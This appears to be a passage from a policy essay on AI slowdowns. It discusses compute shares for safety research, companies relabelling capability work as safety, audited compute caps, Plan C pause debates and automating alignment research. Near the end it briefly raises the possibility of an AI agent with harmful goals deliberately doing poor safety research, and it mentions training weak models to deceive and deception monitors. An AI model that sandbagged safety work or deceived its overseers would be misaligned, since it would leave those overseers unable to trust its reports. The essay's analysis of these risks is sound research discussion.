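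The staff moves may matter more than either delay. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks do less than 12 person-years of work, but if they stay for a year, they do 100. Their departure also slows capability research. If they came from a hypothetical group of 1,000 capability researchers, losing a tenth of the labour would cut the pace by about 6 percent, by Greenblatt's formula. A capability level one year away would then arrive about three weeks late, several times the delay that Lifland expects from the postponed run. The effect would be smaller if AI agents did much of the work. Still, most of the benefit of a pause could come from the transfers that accompany it, even if the pause itself matters little, provided that the company doesn't reverse them in January.

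### What is known about safety's share

The only company figure for safety's share of research compute is Anthropic's 6 percent, from a single week in July 2026. Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues (2024) for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because one measures compute and the other budgets. To reach a third of compute by slowing down alone, without adding safety research, Anthropic would have to cut the compute for its other research by 87 percent.

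Larsen and Dean's figures of 64 percent for capability research and 4 percent for other research describe a hypothetical lab. Four is also about 6 percent of 68, but this is a coincidence and doesn't count as a second measurement.

Gan's estimate that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers comes from real accounts, but not all of that spending was research. If all 73 percent had been research, and 6 percent of that had been safety, safety would have received a little over 4 percent of the total. The real share could be quite different, because the 73 percent is for spending over six months and the 6 percent is for compute in one week.

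In the company filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can shift between research, building new models, customers and internal needs. It also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. In a slowdown, a lab in that position could move chips to safety research whenever it liked, but customers would already be waiting for any that capability research gave up. Anthropic does note one limit on shifting compute, which is that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Chips set up for huge training runs might then be more useful for experiments than for serving customers, which would make safety research more likely to get them.

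Public information about staff is worse. Counts such as "dozens" and "more than 100" come without a total, so we can't calculate what share of staff work on safety. Published papers would be a poor substitute, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability findings secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results. For example, safety could make up half of a lab's papers but only a twentieth of its work.

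Shareholders could make the next such shift harder. Heath pointed out that the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed when it paused its largest run and took on the cost of monitoring. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

### The temptation to relabel

Every figure for safety's share depends on what the company counts as safety, and some work is hard to classify. In August, for example, OpenAI worked on reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. A model that cheats less is safer, but it is also more useful because it does more of what users ask, and training it wastes less effort. OpenAI could therefore honestly count the same experiment as safety or capabilities research.

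As long as no rule depends on whether research is labelled safety or capability work, companies have only reputational reasons to call it safety. A cap on capability research, or a required minimum for safety research, would give them another reason. A Chinese tax programme offers some evidence of how companies respond to such rules. High-tech firms could have their profit tax cut from 25 to 15 percent if they spent enough on research relative to their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu found that many firms reported research spending just above the threshold. Other administrative expenses dropped at the same point, which suggests that firms had relabelled ordinary costs as research. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. Real research also rose, so the incentive partly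 worked.

The Chinese figure may be too low for AI. A tax inspector can, at least in principle, tell an office lease from a laboratory experiment. Capability and safety experiments are harder to tell apart because they use the same chips and often the same people. But with only a handful of frontier labs, inspectors could examine each one far more closely than a tax office can examine thousands of firms.

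The damage from relabelling depends on how much safety research a lab reports. Suppose a lab reports cutting capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent, with its staff and total compute unchanged. If that report is accurate, its pace falls to about 52 percent of what it was, according to Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how the pace changes if some of the reported safety research is really capability research, at the Chinese rate.

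| Reported safety research | Compute really used for capability | Delay to a level one year away |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount, all genuine | 15% | 11 months |
| 11% of compute, 24.2% of it relabelled | 17.7% | 9.4 months |
| 40% of compute, 24.2% of it relabelled | 24.7% | 6.4 months |

Supporters of a slowdown want a generous safety budget, but that budget is also the best place to hide capability research. In the last row, the lab still does about 30 points of genuine safety research, so the policy keeps some value. But relabelling capability research as safety research removes more than 40 percent of the delay.

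Rules based on measuring models rather than research also have loopholes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a lab could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. That trick would be obvious, but catching subtler ones would require skilled auditors who could read the lab's training methods and data.

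### Audited compute accounts and a 15 percent cap

Larsen and Dean propose the kind of records that would have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including the number of hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. Depending on the job, it would also log the model and data involved and whether the results were used in training. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100 chip, because newer chips do more work per hour.

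AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs using Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capability research, which includes the internal use of models to support that research. Separate categories would cover serving customers, running safeguard classifiers, research without significant capability effects, and chips that were switched off or waiting for work. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

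Separating safeguard classifiers from research is useful because OpenAI's new monitoring would otherwise make its safety research look larger, even if no researcher had started anything new.

The accounts could help before any law required a cap. A lab that says it is slowing down gives its rivals little reason to follow if they suspect it of hiding a training run. Verified figures would let them see that it had slowed down. Being able to check this also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint breaks down if firms can hide their progress for too long. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. That would help an auditor find a large undeclared run, but not judge whether an experiment was for safety.

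The second part of the proposal is to move compute out of capability research. The rough estimate of a year's delay assumes a 15 percent cap on that research from January 2027. The cap doesn't require companies to use the freed compute for safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, most of it goes to customers, and safeguard classifiers gain as much as research outside the cap. The proposal includes the audit that OpenAI's pledge lacked, but unlike the pledge, it doesn't reserve compute for safety. A required minimum for safety research, which the AI Futures Project has suggested elsewhere, would fix this, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to relabel capability research as safety research.

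The broad definition of capability research makes relabelling harder, but it would probably also put work on reward hacking under the cap, where it would compete with pure capability research for the same 15 percent. A lab that wanted to stay ahead would use that 15 percent for whatever raised capability most. Alignment research that also improves capability could therefore shrink, even as research with no commercial value grew. A narrower definition would protect this mixed research but make relabelling easier again. Larsen and Dean say the exact line matters little as long as labs can't use exempt compute for work with large capability effects, but applying that condition still requires someone to decide which effects are large.

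Other loopholes have nothing to do with safety. Idle chips make up 7 percent of the illustrated lab's compute, almost half the size of the cap. If the lab secretly used them for capability research, the 11-month delay in the table would fall to about seven months. A lab could also train on its customers' conversations. The disclosure separately lists the part of customer-serving compute that produces this training data. The supply of such data grows when customers get half of all compute instead of a fifth.

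Researchers can also keep improving their methods under a compute cap, and the cap gives them a reason to find ones that need fewer chips. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang and expect almost every way of slowing AI to create one. Under Pachocki's limits, labs would keep improving their pretraining methods and could catch up quickly once the limits ended. Under a compute cap, they would also already have the chips to do so. If the illustrated lab returned from 15 to 64 percent on the day the cap ended, its pace would almost double, not counting any chips it had bought in the meantime.

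Larsen and colleagues still think a slowdown with an overhang can be worthwhile, because the time gained may outweigh the faster progress later, and a government could lift the limits gradually or not at all. Larsen and Dean don't expect the extra year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place. They had little confidence in any particular detail of their plan, but published it quickly in the hope that others would improve it.

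## Whether safety research needs more time or stronger models

How much safety researchers can learn in the extra time may depend on the models they have to study. If safety research needs stronger models than today's, slowing capability research delays safety research too, even if a lab moves every researcher freed by the slowdown into alignment. The evidence on whether it does need them is much weaker than the evidence from patents and grants. It consists mostly of essays, forum posts and personal forecasts, many by people who work at AI companies or want to stop them.

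### What weak models could teach

The main historical argument that safety research needs strong models comes from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI model to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small experiments in reinforcement learning. A pause in 2019 would have given them more time for the same kind of work.

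Amodei applies the argument to 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment.

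The history does suggest that researchers learned little about the behaviour of strong models by studying very weak ones. But the number of safety researchers and their funding also grew after 2020, so the history doesn't show how much of the later progress came from better models. It also doesn't show that today's models are too weak. Amodei claims that they are now good enough, but this is a judgment, and he runs a company that builds them.

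A pause could harm safety research by stopping work that serves both safety and capability, such as training models on people's preferences. This objection applies more to a ban on all capability research than to a limit on large training runs, which would still let researchers try new training methods on smaller models.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage won't be catastrophic. AI models could do much of this work, and he thinks that would help a lot because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but the models would need time too. His argument doesn't assume that weak models are good enough for every kind of safety research. He and Amodei could both be right if researchers learn something from each new generation of models but need more time to learn it than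 they now get.

A slowdown also has to allow that learning. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts progress, from arrangements that also allow alignment research and approve further development once it is safe enough. An international halt alone is easier to design, because judging whether a model is safe enough might require countries to share algorithms and other secrets. Countries could halt first and settle the rest later, but Carlsmith warns that they might not have long, because better algorithms keep making any chips outside the agreement more powerful, and algorithmic research is hard to monitor. A halt that ended before anyone had organised the safety research would mostly have postponed the danger.

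### Three claims about time

People who disagree about a slowdown often run together three claims:

- Time helps at any capability level.
- Time helps most just before models become dangerous.
- Only stronger models help.

Suppose models pass through three generations, A, B and C, before they become dangerous, and each generation lasts a year at full speed. The table shows, in invented units, how much safety research would get done under each claim before models become dangerous.

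| If this claim is true | Safety research with A, B and C | Total at full speed | With a one-year pause at A | With a one-year pause at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time helps at any level | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Time helps most just before danger | 5, 10, 20 | 35 | 40 | 55 |
| Only stronger models help | 10, 10, 10, then nothing more to learn | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If only stronger models help safety research, a pause delays both the research and the dangerous models by a year, so the world reaches those models with the same 30 units of safety research as before. The objection that a slowdown "delays safety too" therefore gives a reason to expect no benefit from it rather than harm. Any harm would have to come from something that continues during the pause, such as the risk from models already in use or the progress of a rival that has not slowed down.

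To test whether more time helps safety research at any level of model capability, a funder could pay researchers to spend another year studying an openly available model that is two years old, then count how many of their findings also hold for the newest models. A steady supply of such findings would support the claim. A dwindling number of findings, or findings that applied only to the old model, would count against it.

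Whether time helps most just before models become dangerous depends on how quickly safety methods go out of date. Researchers could measure this by taking ten methods developed on last year's models and ten developed on models from three years ago, and testing them all on the newest model. If eight of the newer methods worked but only two of the older ones did, late research would look much more valuable than early research. In Gan's takeoff model, too, a later pause was best only if stronger models made safety research more productive and early results lost their value.

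To show that only stronger models help, researchers would have to find a safety problem that they could not reproduce in a weaker model. They can already train a weak model to deceive people and then test remedies on it. If those remedies also worked on a stronger model that had learned to deceive without such training, the weak model would have been good enough for studying that problem. If the remedies repeatedly failed on the stronger model, researchers would have to wait for stronger models to study the problem.

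Whether safety research needs more time or stronger models may depend on the problem. A method for reading a model's internal activity might carry over from small models to large ones, but a test for deception might be worthless until models can deceive. The most important test of these methods requires a dangerous model, so nobody can run it before such a model exists.

### Saving the time for the last moment

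In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop building it even if others continue. He called this SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander's Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he doesn't want its supporters to ruin the chances of Plan C.

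In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) describes Plan C. The companies that care most about alignment race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up.

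Plan C assumes that research time is most valuable just before models become dangerous. In the table's second row, a month of research on generation C is worth about 1.7 units, so three months match a full year on generation A. A company with a six-month lead would therefore do well to save it until then. But in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 thinks Anthropic is following much the same plan and expects it to end up with less than a month's lead.

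Racing to build the lead also leaves less time for safety research. If the careful companies' efforts made each generation a tenth shorter, safety research would lose 3.5 of its 35 units. A lead of about two months, spent entirely on safety research at generation C, would only offset that loss. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander recognises that the case for SURA is stronger if racing uses up valuable time, so part of their disagreement is about how much the leading labs speed up everyone else.

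This calculation leaves out a strong argument for Plan C. If the careful companies stopped and a careless one took the lead, the new leader might do half as much safety research at each generation. At the same speed, that would lose 17.5 units, far more than racing loses in the example. The loss would be smaller if the careful companies' former capability researchers kept doing safety work that the new leader could use.

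A conditional pause could avoid part of this dilemma. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that stops its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller capability experiments, but resumes if other labs don't pause too. Its staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. The lab could define the pause around its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival.

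Irving also disputes Alexander's view that it is simply easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to an outright one. A conditional agreement requires them to promise to act on the kind of ambiguous evidence that companies don't usually act on. Irving's own plan may run into a similar difficulty later, when the lab has to decide whether its rivals have followed. The plan also doesn't determine how many people would move into safety research, since product work would need staff too. A survey could ask capability researchers whether they would move to alignment, move to products or leave for a lab that was still racing. Their answers would only be stated intentions, but would give a first estimate of how much effort such a pause would redirect.

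Vitalik objects to Plan C because any group that thinks it is the good side could use the same argument to justify racing. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful version and openly nationalistic calls for American dominance. If every lab plans to switch to safety at the last moment, research will stay focused on capability until then, and the labs will never make the switch if they misjudge the moment or can't agree on a pause.

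Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. Because a late pause might not happen, it is worth less than the table suggests. In the second row, a late pause adds 20 units and an early one adds 5. If the early pause is certain, waiting is better only if the late one has more than a one in four chance of happening.

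Even if a pause happens, the extra time could be wasted, and the pause would then only delay AI. Alexander earlier asked about pause activism, "is there a plan for what to do with the pause?" He also imagined a history with no discussions of alignment to inspire the founders of today's AI companies. AI might then have arrived one to five years later, but he thought nobody would have used those years strategically.

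### Whether a stop could become permanent

If more time helps safety research at any level of AI capability, a longer pause is better for that research, but it may do harm in other ways. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers the harm from regulating AI too much tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, which she sees as the less harmful mistake. She also thinks there is little risk that a pause in AI development would last an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

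wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite. On this account, two forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and a rapid increase in investment that depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum and probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest. After that, only Moore's law would remain. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate risk of catastrophe.

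Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, while Moore's law has historically meant a doubling about every two years. At the slower rate, a sixteenfold increase would take eight years instead of two. Grace and wolajacy are both predicting how investors would react to a halt that has no precedent in AI at today's scale. AI funding returned after the collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s, but the recovery took years and the sums were far smaller.

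An AI winter could help safety research or make no difference to it, depending on who pays for the research. Suppose university researchers add 5 units of safety research a year to the work of the lab in the opening example. At full speed, the next level arrives in two years, after the lab has done 20 units of safety research and the universities 10. If the collapse cuts all of the lab's research to a quarter, the next level takes eight years. The lab still does 20 units in that time, but the universities do 40, which doubles the total from 30 to 60. If the collapse also cuts university safety research to a quarter, the total stays at 30 and the winter only delays the next level.

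Foundations and governments could make a long halt much more useful by protecting safety funding before the halt started. They would also have to keep researchers interested in a field with no new models, perhaps for years. If researchers had little left to learn from the old models, the protected money would buy less and less useful research. A halt lasting decades might also end before anyone was ready, because governments change and agreements break down.

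Campaigning for a slowdown can take money and people away from safety research. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their effort between the two. They revised their statements in private until neither wanted further changes, and their positions moved much closer together. The exchange is modest evidence that the two approaches are easier to reconcile than public arguments suggest, though it involved only two people who were willing to change their minds.

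### AI agents as safety researchers

Stronger models could give safety researchers something better to study, and could also do safety research themselves. Agents also remove one of the main obstacles to redirecting research. Myers found that money moves scientists to new subjects only slowly, but a lab can give thousands of agents a new subject in an afternoon. If agents could do alignment research as well as capability research, a lab could redirect most of its effort, or reverse the change, almost at once.

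Much safety research is harder to check than capabilities research, which makes it harder to automate. If an agent finds a way to train a model with fewer chips, the lab can measure the saving. It has no comparable measure for whether a theory of alignment is right or whether a model is hiding its intentions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo contrasts alignment research with renewable energy, which climate activists helped to fund. He thinks alignment research is much harder to accelerate, partly because its metrics are less clear and partly because money is less of a bottleneck.

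Clear measures also help a lab train its agents, since reinforcement learning works best when success is easy to distinguish from failure. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate capability research than safety research. And an agent with harmful goals might deliberately do poor safety research, which people would have trouble noticing.

Safety research has an advantage in that some of it needs few chips. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if agents multiplied a capability team's labour by ten and its chips stayed the same, the team would work only about 3.5 times as fast. If the exponent were, say, 0.9 for safety research that uses few chips, the same increase in labour would make that research almost eight times as fast.

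Checking can easily cancel that advantage. If agents sped up only half of the safety team's tasks tenfold and people had to do the rest, the team would do 1.8 times as much work, but its research would advance only 1.7 times as fast. To keep up with the capability team, agents would have to take over about 84 percent of the safety tasks. The 0.9 is invented, but the example shows that safety research could fall behind even though extra labour helps it more.

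The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on which research is automated first. Suppose agents make the lab in the opening example ten times as fast at capability research but no faster at safety research. The lab then reaches the next level in 2.4 months instead of two years, and does 2 units of safety work in that time instead of 20. Slowing capability research to its old pace would restore all 20 units without moving anyone into safety. The slowdown would mainly keep automation from reducing safety's share of research.

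The same lab could give safety researchers each new model first. In the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model for capability research, the lab would do 3.8 units of safety work if agents made safety research ten times as fast, but only 0.4 if they did not speed it up at all. A head start helps little until agents can do the work, so companies and funders would gain more from it if they first turned safety problems into tasks that agents can do and people can check. For example, they could build test models with known faults and see whether agents find them.

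Automated alignment research could also speed up capability research. Ngo worries that Resolution, a well-funded organisation hiring alignment researchers, will produce a lot of capability progress by trying to automate alignment research. This is plausible because an agent that can design experiments, write code and interpret results for alignment research could probably do the same for capability research. Even an organisation that redirected all its effort to safety might therefore speed up capability research elsewhere.

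People who want a controlled slowdown and people who want a complete stop often disagree about how far to trust AI agents to do safety research. The first group would keep improving models as far as people can confidently control them, then use them for as much safety research as possible. Supporters of a complete stop think a model capable of the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to rely on. A useful test would give agents difficult safety questions that people have studied for years, without showing them the answers. Good results would support using agents for new questions of similar difficulty, but would be weaker evidence for using them on questions whose answers no person can check.

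### When researchers expect little time

The time researchers expect to have also affects which safety research they do. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving easier, and Anthropic was already building monitors on such tools, although they were not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

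A slowdown could change which safety projects a lab pursues, and therefore the kind of knowledge they produce, without changing safety's share of the lab's research. Suppose a full explanation of how models work would take four years and be worth 100 if it came in time, and a monitoring tool would take 18 months and be worth 30. A team that estimates a 20 percent chance of having four years and a 90 percent chance of having 18 months should build the tool, which has an expected value of 27, compared with 20 for the explanation. If a slowdown raised those chances to 40 and 95 percent, the expected values would be 40 for the explanation and 28.5 for the tool, so the team should work on the explanation.

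A long and credible slowdown could in this way redirect safety researchers toward deeper questions without increasing their number. A short delay probably could not do this. For example, the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced three days before the interpretability update adds little to an 18-month horizon.

The time the team expected to have may explain only part of its decision. The old approach was difficult and the new one looked promising, which would have been reasons to change even with decades left. Better evidence would come from asking safety teams which projects they would start if they were guaranteed three more years, and then seeing what they did if a slowdown gave them those years.
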